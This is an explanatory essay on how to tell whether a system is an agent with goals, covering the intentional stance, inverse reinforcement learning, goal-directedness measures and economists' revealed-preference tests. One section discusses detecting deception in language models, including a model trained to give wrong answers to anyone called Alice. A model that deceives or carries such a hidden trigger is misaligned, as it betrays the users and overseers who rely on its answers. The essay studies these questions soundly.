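If the claim is only that we have to decide what we mean before we can classify something, it is true, but it is equally true of deciding whether a virus is alive. It doesn't follow that all frames are equally good. In physics, speed depends on a reference frame, but a passenger on a train and a person on the platform can each work out what the other will measure. Abel and colleagues offer no comparable rule for translating between frames of agency. They do suggest that we could choose frames by how well they predict or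 explain, as Dennett does. By that standard, attributing a goal to the broken thermostat is useless, because saying that its output is stuck predicts just as much.

People still have some freedom in choosing which systems to describe as agents, because, like Jones and Brown, they want to predict different things and tolerate different amounts of error. Two observers might reasonably disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent, but it would be much harder to defend a frame in which a lectern is an agent and a chess program isn't.

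### Shah's objection

Some AI safety researchers have adopted Dennett's account as a definition of agency. Rohin Shah accepts it as an explanation of the human concept, but objects that arguments about AI risk can't rest on it. Those arguments predict that an AI system will do something new and catastrophic after its release, usually on the grounds that it is an agent with the wrong goal. But if being an agent only means that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour, we still need a reason to expect the stance to work in this new situation. It may have worked in every situation we have observed, but none of them involved human extinction.

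The word "agent" can obscure the gap between what a system has done so far and everything it might do. If the word refers to behaviour so far, the premise is well supported but leaves open what the system will do next. If it refers to all possible behaviour, the prediction of catastrophe follows more easily, but the premise assumes what is in doubt. Shah thinks the argument needs something else, such as details of how the system works, experimental trends, or evidence about what kinds of solution training favours.

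One reply is that we can require an intentional description to keep working in new situations. Building such a description would require assumptions about the system's design and training. We would use the intentional stance to define what we are trying to establish, but our reasons for believing it would come from those assumptions, so this reply concedes most of Shah's point.

Bennett had faced the same question about animals. Suppose we have seen an animal get food by running, swimming and climbing. Why should we expect it to dig, if digging is now the only way to get food? Its past behaviour might have been a collection of unrelated habits. Bennett gives two possible reasons to expect digging. Evolution may have preserved the mechanisms behind the animal's past behaviour because they got its ancestors food, in which case it probably has others that do the same. Or the animal may be able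 to learn which movements bring food, and may have learned to dig when we weren't watching.

Training could play a similar role for an AI system. If developers reward a system for completing many kinds of task, they have some reason to expect it to find new ways of completing them. Training gives less support to predictions about situations very unlike those the system was trained on. It also doesn't show which goal the system acquired, because several goals may have led to the same rewarded behaviour, as with the fly and the bark.

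### Applying the stance to language models

People who use language models take the intentional stance all the time. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a programmer who decides that a model is confused because it thinks he is using a different software tool, and corrects the prompt. The paper argues that this stance is the best available way to explain such models. Knowing about a model's graphics chips or network layers hardly helps someone get a useful answer from it.

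A commenter on the essay objected that there is no single intentional stance. When we say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warm, we don't expect it to make long-term plans. We have one set of expectations for thermostats and another for people, and would have to learn a third for language models. On this view, most of the predictive power comes from the details we fill in, and calling a model an agent supplies few of them.

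Philosophers also disagree about whether success with the stance shows that a model really has beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that the usefulness of attributing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it is an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rejects this kind of reasoning, arguing that behaviour that invites talk of beliefs isn't evidence of them, and that claims about artificial minds need independent support. It describes the stance as a practical strategy without metaphysical implications, but Dennett made a much stronger claim in 1981, that predictive success is all there is to belief. The two papers also discuss different evidence, since a chatbot's fluency may invite talk of beliefs without making that talk useful for prediction.

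*AI Wellbeing* (2025) relies less on Dennett. It considers language agents, which combine a language model with other components and represent beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences. It concludes that these agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts, including some that require internal representations. It allows that they might not qualify on one account, because their internal organisation differs so much from ours.

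Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept a version of Dennett's criterion but find it hard to use to tell whether a model is trying to deceive someone. They compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is more likely to be acting from habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably also following a habit, much like Bennett's sea creature.

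Such tests are harder to run on a language model because both its beliefs and its goals are uncertain. We can usually infer what an animal believes from what it does because we know roughly what it wants. A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt. If an experimenter describes a new situation and the model then says something false, the description may have changed what it believes, led it to play a role, or given it a reason to lie.

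Often the best evidence that a person is lying is that they act against what they say. A model that only converses has no actions to compare with its statements, so if its statements conflict, we can't tell which one reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that carry out tasks, such as writing and running software, because their actions can contradict their statements.

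## Inferring goals from behaviour

We can infer what a system wants from its actions only if we know how good it is at getting what it wants. Suppose a father loses every game of chess he plays against his daughter. He may be a strong player who wants her to win, or a terrible player who wants to win himself. This problem matters because some researchers hope to build AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that even knowing what a person would do in every situation doesn't determine the goal behind their behaviour, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

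### One policy with three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The pair (p, R) explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose the father always makes the move most likely to lose him the game. Let R be 1 if his daughter wins and −1 if he wins. At least three kinds of pair explain his play:

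| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the father |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the move with the highest expected reward | R | He wants her to win and is good at losing |
| Anti-rational: picks the move with the lowest expected reward | −R | He wants to win and always does what helps least |
| Indifferent: makes the same moves whatever the reward | Any | His moves have nothing to do with what he wants |

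The anti-rational explanation has a counterpart for every planner, including imperfect ones. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs then cancel:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

If the father wants to lose but sometimes wins by miscalculating, the same games also fit a father who wants to win but plans as if he wanted to lose, and makes the same miscalculations.

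Watching more games can't show which of the three explanations is right, because they all predict the same move in every position. Asking him what he wants only gives us more behaviour to explain, since a man who always defeats his own purposes might also choose his words badly. But the difference matters for how an AI assistant should act: it should help him lose if the rational explanation is right and help him win if the anti-rational one is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best possible result is at least half as large as the worst shortfall any assistant could have.

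### Why simplicity does not help

The anti-rational father seems a needlessly complicated idea, so we might hope to exclude him by preferring explanations with short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails. Any pair that explains a policy also provides a way to compute it, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest program for any such pair:

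$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c$$

We can turn a program for the policy into the indifferent explanation just by adding an instruction to ignore the reward, so the length of that explanation is always within a constant of the shortest one's. The same is true of the explanation that combines Shah's utility function, which awards a point for each action the policy prescribes, with a planner that takes whichever action immediately earns the most points. Turning any explanation into its opposite requires adding only two minus signs.

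Like other results about program length, this one depends on the reference machine. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a machine on which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, need only short programs.

They also argue, without a proof, that the explanation most people would find sensible is more complex than the policy. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify how much of each price reflects a liking for chocolate and how much is a mistake, while the policy contains only the price. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, separate preferences from mistakes differently, so the policy alone probably doesn't determine the separation. Even if this part of the argument is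 wrong, simplicity still wouldn't single out the sensible explanation, because that explanation would have an opposite of about the same length.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Others suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the indifferent planner and Shah's function when each has to explain the whole policy alone, but one could still meet the requirement by using the indifferent planner for some situations and Shah's function for the others.

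### Assumptions that would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In the chess example, three such assumptions would help a lot. If people generally do better than chance at getting what they want, the father isn't anti-rational. If he would play differently if he wanted something else, he isn't indifferent. If he cares who wins, and not about making particular moves for their own sake, Shah's function is wrong too. These are added premises, which most of us accept without noticing. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share some assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about what others want.

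Inverse reinforcement learning often makes the more specific assumption that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that the better an action serves their goals, the more likely they are to take it. This assumption works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone always underestimates how long a journey takes, the assumption implies that they like being late.

Looking inside the system might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she stays in even though he has been betting as if he has them. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If we could read her algorithm, we could check whether it estimates her chances from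 the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know which parts of the algorithm represent the cards and which represent Bob, which is hard to establish in a brain. In practice we might watch what she does when she can see Bob's hand, but that assumes she then acts in her own interests.

### Agents and devices

Just to predict the father's moves, we don't need to choose among the three explanations. Saying that he has a goal helps us predict them only if some other kind of description could have predicted them better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this comparison explicit. It contrasts an *agent*, described by a utility function that it pursues more or less well, with a *device*, described by a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance.

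Let x be what a system has observed and y what it has done. The probability of its behaviour under each hypothesis is an average over all the devices or utility functions considered, with weights w:

$$M_{\text{device}}=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_{\text{agent}}=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x)$$

Here π_u is a policy that usually takes one of the best actions for u and sometimes makes a mistake. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

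$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}}+M_{\text{device}}}$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. That gives 24 possible situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent knew the whole grid and wanted to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better:

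| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

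The direct trip to the magenta balloon makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The inefficient trip to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence, because it is longer and a device that senses one square at a time would rarely reach that balloon. The score of 30.3 for the triangle that switched balloons comes from a model in which agents occasionally change their goals. With a fixed goal, the agent score is 92.1, and the device is the better explanation.

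The method compares only these two hypotheses. It gives a 92 per cent probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, although neither describes its movement well. Treating each move as a random choice among four directions would score 138.6, better than either hypothesis.

The result depends heavily on which agents and devices are allowed. The goals considered did not include avoiding walls, and a longer list might have made the wall-following triangle look more like an agent. If we instead allow every computable device and weight them by program length, some devices will contain a planning program and pursue goals themselves. The odds in favour of an agent then can't exceed a limit set by the length of that planning program, however long we watch. If we also penalise devices for their running time but let agents plan without penalty, almost everything may look like an agent.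 Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by penalising complex goals twice as heavily. Whether the triangle counts as an agent therefore depends partly on how heavily we penalise planning, and we can't work out the right penalty from its movements.

They accept that the result depends on the observer. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without looking ahead. It works as a device, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

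### Comparing a goal with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming that the system is competent, they consider every level of expected utility it could achieve. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, and then they use whichever of these policies predicts best. They call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

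$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\ln\hat\pi(D\mid\text{observations})-\ln\frac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here D is a decision, |D| is the number of options, and π̂ ranges over the most random policies.

In the paper's example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction therefore gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess, the figure is ln ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

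A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance, but they leave it unsigned for simplicity. We could infer from a negative score that the mouse avoids the cheese, but not whether it dislikes cheese or is anti-rational. To decide that, we would still need an assumption like those in the chess example.

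When we don't know an agent's goal, we can look for the utility function that gives the highest goal-directedness score. If any utility function were allowed, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, because we could use Shah's utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore have the user choose which variables utility may depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and exclude the mouse's actions. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little, because the text consists of the model's actions.

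One test of the measure used CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it off course. An optimal policy for a goal of one square had a MEG of 37.8 for its own reward function. When the goal covered four squares, this fell to 18.9, because success was easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. A neural network trained to find the utility function over squares that best explained each policy found one that scored 35.4 for the four-square case. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained it better than the goal it was optimal for.

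The gap was larger for imperfect policies. When the agent acted at random 10 per cent of the time, its MEG was 2.4 for the true reward function and 26.1 for the best one the network found. A high score is therefore evidence that *some* goal predicts the behaviour well, but that goal may not be the one the designers built in. The network can also miss the best utility function, so its scores are lower bounds. For the one-square goal, the best function it found scored 34.3, although the true reward function scored 37.8.

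MEG also depends on where the system spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar situations may not do so in new ones, which was Shah's worry about definitions of agency based on the intentional stance. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the system's surroundings and checking whether the goal still predicts the system's behaviour, but they leave this for later work.

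### Random goals and short goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, count how many goals a policy serves. They compare the chance of getting a policy by drawing a random reward function and optimising it with the chance of getting the same policy by picking actions at random:

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward, then optimise})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}$$

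In the two-room example, suppose we draw a reward for each room independently from the same continuous distribution. One room is then better, so "go to A and remain" and "go to B and remain" each have a 1/2 probability of being best. Picking one of the four policies at random gives each a probability of 1/4. G is therefore 2 for the two "remain" policies and 0 for "never move" and "always move". If the reward can also depend on the action, each of the four policies is best for some reward functions, so G is not 0 for any of them.

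Xu and Rivera also consider *sparse* reward functions, which reward only a few states or transitions. Sparseness is their substitute for simplicity, intended to exclude contrived goals. In practice they estimate G by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. In small simulated environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state for ever. Optimised policies did this less often and tended to pass through states with more exits, which fits Turner and colleagues' work on power-seeking. But the classifier couldn't reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. (It did better on a language model, but there it detected how Xu and Rivera had trained the model, which is only indirect evidence about goals.)

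The method had little to detect in environments with no particular structure. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 random reward functions for such an environment, and the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. If almost all policies are about equally likely to be optimal for a random reward function, we learn almost nothing from finding that a policy is optimal for one.

Vanessa Kosoy's approach, which belongs to a research programme described in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), limits goals by description length. Xu and Rivera give the definition as

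$$g(\pi)=\sup_{u,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(u,M)\Big)$$

Here u is a utility function and M is a reference machine, which supplies a universal prior over environments. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π at maximising u under that prior. If the simplest such policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, and u and M together take 500, the score for this goal is 9,500. The system's overall score is the highest score for any goal.

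Shah's construction scores close to zero, because describing his utility function takes about as many bits as describing the policy. A robot that only twitches also scores close to zero, because a very short program can match it. A random policy may need a long description, but for any simple goal there is probably a simple policy that does just as well. At the other extreme, AIXI has an infinite score because no program can match it.

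Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about short programs is also a problem for this definition. With unlimited time, a short program can play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation. The program is hardly longer than the rules of the game, so even a brilliant chess player would get a low score for the goal of winning at chess. To score the player highly, we would have to count running time as well as length. Xu and Rivera point out that computing the score also requires a search over all utility functions and all universal machines. They propose their own ratio partly because it is easier to estimate.

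### Whether any measure can be objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, measures of it show only how well a formal model fits a system.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to MEG is that it makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. Their example is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 in such cases, which is the score of a mouse that moves at random. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this proof, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. This is true only in the sense that none of those behaviours provides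 any evidence of a goal.

A better objection is that we can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate some of these possibilities by offering the mouse different food, as Bennett suggested for the animal that snapped at a bit of bark. In CliffWorld, MEG distinguished a broad goal from a narrow one, but it scored the narrow goal higher for a policy that was optimal for the broad one. This supports Rajcic and Søgaard's claim that a score doesn't reveal a system's true goal. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation we test, no behavioural measure can distinguish them.

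They also describe two mice that respond to each other's movements. To predict one, we may have to model what it believes about the other, including what it thinks the other believes about it, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. This is a serious limitation for anyone studying AI systems that interact with people or with one another. There may still be a fact to measure, since many well-defined quantities are too hard to compute. If we keep the second mouse's policy fixed, we can treat that mouse as part of the first one's environment, like the wind in CliffWorld. But the score then wouldn't measure how the mice would adapt if one of them changed its policy.

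Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise attempts to find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different settings of the weights can achieve the same goal, but they admit that the failure might be due to the classifiers they used. The experiment has little bearing on behavioural measures, because someone could probably tell which task a network had learned by giving it examples from both. It is also doubtful that a network that only sorts points has a goal in the sense that matters here, since it doesn't bring anything about in an environment.

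Each of these methods depends on choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Orseau and colleagues choose lists of agents and devices, MacDermott and colleagues choose variables, Xu and Rivera choose a distribution over rewards, and Kosoy's definition requires a way to measure length. But once researchers state their choices, they can't get whatever answer they like. Two people who use the same grid, balloons and devices will agree that the triangle running in circles looks like a device. MacDermott and colleagues claim little more than this when they describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. They warn that a low score may mean only that nobody measured the right variable.

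Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. They would prefer to run realistic simulations of many interacting agents and watch for features such as persistence, without attributing goals to anything. Someone would still have to decide what counts as persistence and what it is directed towards. They also concede that a simulation based on how people use AI agents today may be a poor guide to how people will use them later.

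## Measuring how much a theory rules out

Economists who describe shoppers as maximising utility have the same difficulty as researchers looking for a system's goals, because both observe only behaviour. Over several decades, economists have worked out which purchases would contradict the description and how likely a shopper who maximises nothing would be to make such purchases. More recently, they have begun to score other theories in a similar way.

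### Budget lines that cross

Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on apples and bread. In the first week an apple costs $1 and a loaf $2. In the second week an apple costs $2 and a loaf $1.

| Week | Apples | Loaves | Cost of this basket | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | $12 | $9 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | $12 | $9 |

In the first week she could have bought the second basket and kept $3, so she seems to prefer the first basket, but in the second week she seems to prefer the second. If she always likes having more, no utility function over apples and bread fits both choices.

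On a graph, the baskets that cost exactly $12 form a line for each week, and the two lines cross at four apples and four loaves. Her choices contradict each other if she buys fewer than four apples in the first week and fewer than four loaves in the second, because each basket would then have cost less than $12 in the other week.

Suppose that prices stay the same in the second week but her budget doubles to $24. The budget lines no longer cross. She couldn't have afforded any $24 basket in the first week, so we can't tell from her first choice how she ranks those baskets, and no pair of choices is contradictory. An economist with only this kind of data cannot refute utility maximisation, whatever she buys.

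With more than two purchases, contradictions can also run through a chain. One basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the shopper bought it when she could have afforded the other, or if a series of such comparisons links them. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* requires that if basket x is revealed preferred to basket y, she never buys y when x costs less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function fits them all. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give a third equivalent condition, which is that there are numbers U and λ, with every λ positive, such that for every pair of weeks i and j

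$$U_i\le U_j+\lambda_j\,p_j\cdot(x_i-x_j)$$

Here x is the basket bought in a given week, p is that week's prices, and the last term compares what the two baskets cost in week j. We can read U as the utility of a basket and λ as the value of an extra dollar. For the shopper, the inequalities become U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁, so each basket would have to be worse than the other. A computer can quickly check whether any values of U and λ satisfy the inequalities, even for a long list of purchases.

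The utility function has to be increasing because a function that gives every basket the same utility would fit any purchases. It also has to depend only on what is in the basket, because if the shopper could value apples differently in different weeks, her choices would be consistent again, just as Maurice's were once he distinguished two ways of staying home.

Afriat also proposed an index of how serious a contradiction is. It equals 1 if the purchases are consistent. For this shopper it is 0.75, because the contradiction disappears if we count a comparison only when the rejected basket cost less than 75 per cent of what she spent. Researchers have used the index to test language models. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) stresses that many utility functions may fit the same purchases, and that consistency does not restrict which objective a system has.

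### Tests against random choice

A shopper whose purchases are consistent with maximising utility may have passed the test only because it was easy. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) compares a shopper who passes after ten trips to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. An easy test has low *power*, meaning that someone who isn't maximising utility would rarely fail it.

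Gary Becker had imagined consumers who choose at random from their budget lines. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used such consumers to calculate power, treating every way of dividing the budget as equally likely. In the example, a random shopper could afford up to twelve apples in the first week, so she buys fewer than four with probability 1/3. She buys fewer than four loaves in the second week with the same probability. She fails the test only if she does both, so the test's power is 1/9. A utility maximiser always passes and a random shopper passes eight times in nine, so passing multiplies the odds that a shopper is a maximiser by only 9/8. If the budget lines don't cross, the power is zero and passing is no evidence that a shopper is a maximiser.

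An experimenter can increase the test's power by making the two weeks' prices more alike. If the more expensive good costs $1.10 instead of $2, a random shopper fails it 23 per cent of the time. But the contradictions also become less serious, because the worst possible one wastes about 9 per cent of her budget instead of half.

Few people shop at random, so a test that is good at detecting random shoppers may be bad at detecting more realistic departures from utility maximisation. In 2013, Andreoni and colleagues proposed drawing the artificial choices from those that people in the data had made. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) shifts the burden of proof by assuming that a shopper chooses at random unless her purchases are good evidence that she approximately maximises utility.

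Gauthier and colleagues avoid specifying an alternative to utility maximisation. They assume that a shopper's purchases change smoothly as prices change, and that the economist observes her at randomly drawn prices. With enough observations, any smooth rule that fits them must be close to the rule she follows. If her rule is far from every utility-maximising rule, no utility-maximising rule will fit, and she will fail the test. They calculate how many observations are enough to detect a departure of a given size. To use the result, the economist must know how sharply the shopper's purchases can respond to prices, which Gauthier and colleagues admit may be hard to determine.

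### Selten's index

The same reasoning applies to any theory that permits some outcomes and excludes others. Selten, in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, scores such a theory by

$$m=r-a$$

where r, the *hit rate*, is the share of its predictions that are correct, and a, the *area*, is the share of all possible outcomes that it permits. A theory that permits everything is always correct, but it scores 1 − 1 = 0. A negative score means that the theory does worse than we would expect if outcomes were random. In the apples and bread example, utility maximisation permits 8/9 of the possible choices. If every shopper passes, it scores 1/9. If only 80 per cent pass, it scores about −0.09, although a hit rate of 80 per cent sounds impressive.

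The index can also score explanations of the robot with two rooms. Utility over histories permits all four of its policies, while reward that depends only on the room makes just two of them uniquely optimal, "go to A and remain" and "go to B and remain". Suppose we see that the robot goes to A and remains there:

| Theory | Hit rate | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It maximises some utility function over histories | 1 | 1 | 0 |
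| Its policy is uniquely optimal for some reward over rooms | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Its policy is uniquely optimal, and room A has the higher reward | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

If the robot always moves instead, the first theory still scores 0, the second scores −1/2 and the third −1/4. Without the word "uniquely", the second theory would also score 0 whatever the robot did, because all four policies tie if the rewards are equal.

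### More goods, less content

One might expect consistency to be harder when there are more goods to keep track of. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of shopping trips, the opposite happens once there are enough goods. In one of their examples, two crossing budget lines for two goods leave 40/49, or about 82 per cent, of possible choices consistent. Adding a third good raises this to about 95 per cent. In general, if there are K goods, the area is at least

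$$A_K\ge 1-Ce^{-cK}$$

where C depends on the number of trips and c on how prices vary. The theorem assumes that no price ratio becomes extreme and that relative prices keep varying as more goods are added.

Extending the apples and bread example to twenty goods shows why. Ten cost $1 in the first week and $2 in the second, and the other ten do the reverse. The shopper contradicts herself only if she spends more than two-thirds of her budget on the more expensive ten in both weeks. With one good of each kind, a random shopper does this one time in nine. With ten of each kind, random differences between goods mostly cancel out, so she usually spends about half her budget on each group, and her chance of a contradiction falls to about 0.4 per cent.

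Crawford and Tian estimated how quickly this happens at realistic prices, using grocery records from 2,100 households around Denver. With ten shopping trips, more than 90 per cent of possible choices are consistent with the theory once there are nine goods. With fifty trips, the figure reaches 95 per cent at twenty goods. Choosing the budgets carefully lowers the share, but with 25 trips and twenty goods, a common experimental design still leaves 60 per cent of choices consistent.

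Stronger assumptions about preferences rule out more. With 24 goods and ten trips, 99.96 per cent of choices are consistent with some utility function. This falls to 66 per cent if total utility must be the sum of separate utilities for three groups of eight goods, and to 0.5 per cent with six groups of four. The added premise that the groups are separate then accounts for nearly all the choices ruled out, and that premise could easily be false.

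These results concern shoppers who choose at random. In the twenty-good example, utility maximisation always rules out the choices of a shopper who spends 90 per cent of her budget on whatever has become more expensive. But such choices make up a tiny share of the possibilities when we count every division of the budget equally.

### Counting near misses

Selten's index treats a theory that narrowly misses the data the same as one that is badly wrong. *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, January 2026) shows why this matters. Suppose the data consist of two numbers between 0 and 1. One theory requires the second number to be larger than the first. Another divides the square of possible pairs into a grid and permits every other cell. Both permit half the possibilities, but the second comes close to fitting any data.

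Selten's measure has a further problem with theories that have a few adjustable parameters, as Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*. The predictions of a three-parameter theory about 25 quantities form a three-dimensional surface in a 25-dimensional space. This surface has zero volume, so by Selten's measure every such theory is as restrictive as possible, even if the surface passes close to almost every point.

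Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure how badly a theory fits made-up data. They draw many artificial data sets f from an *eligible set*, fit the theory to each as well as possible, and compare its average error with that of a simple baseline:

$$\text{restrictiveness}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_f\,[\,\text{error of the best-fitting version of the theory}\,]}{\mathbb{E}_f\,[\,\text{error of the baseline}\,]}$$

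A theory that fits everything has a restrictiveness of 0, and one that fits no better than the baseline has a restrictiveness of 1. The theory that the second number is larger scores about 0.30, and the grid scores 0.02. In a 2020 draft of the paper, Fudenberg and colleagues describe restrictiveness as a quantitative extension of falsifiability. Their example of a vacuous theory is utility maximisation with preferences that may depend in any way on the available options.

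They report restrictiveness alongside *completeness*, the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a theory achieves on real data. In one application, they study the sums of money that 179 people considered as good as each of 25 two-prize gambles. *Cumulative prospect theory* explains such valuations by allowing that people distort probabilities and value extra money less as the prize grows. *Disappointment aversion* assumes that people especially dislike results worse than the gamble's value to them. In eligible data, each valuation had to lie between the two prizes, and better gambles had to have higher valuations.

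Another application concerns how people play 466 simple games for the first time. In the *Poisson cognitive hierarchy model*, some players choose at random, some choose the best reply to random play, and the rest reply to a mixture of less sophisticated players. In a simpler model, *logit level-1*, everyone replies to random play but makes mistakes.

| Theory | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
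|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Poisson cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.992 | 0.436 |
| Logit level-1 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.727 |

Prospect theory fits the real valuations extremely well, but it also removes 72 per cent of the baseline's error on made-up valuations, so its success is weaker evidence than it looks. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts real play only moderately well. Because it fits almost no made-up patterns of play, though, its success must reflect something about how people play.

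Fudenberg and colleagues also checked which parameters of prospect theory are worth including. The parameter that controls how sharply people distort probabilities greatly improves the fit and makes the theory only slightly less restrictive. Adding the parameter that raises or lowers all the distorted probabilities improves the fit only slightly but makes the theory much less restrictive. Two theories with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in how much they rule out.

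### Theories with their usual parameters

Economists who use prospect theory consider some of its parameter values more plausible than others. Earlier experiments suggest a range for each parameter. Einsiedler treats these expectations as part of the theory and scores it by drawing parameter values from the literature instead of choosing the ones that best fit the new data.

Einsiedler applied this to the same 25 gambles, using a different scale on which always guessing the midpoint between the prizes has a restrictiveness of 0.25. Prospect theory's equations alone score 0.140. The requirement to value better gambles more highly, which the equations imply, scores 0.046 on its own. Adding the parameter values from the literature raises prospect theory's score to 0.956, so those values exclude most of what the equations permit.

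| Theory | Restrictiveness of the equations | With the literature's parameters | Completeness when fitted | Completeness with the literature's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.140 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 0.641 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.281 | 0.956 | 0.626 | 0.020 |
| Expected utility | 0.336 | 0.877 | 0.616 | 0.521 |

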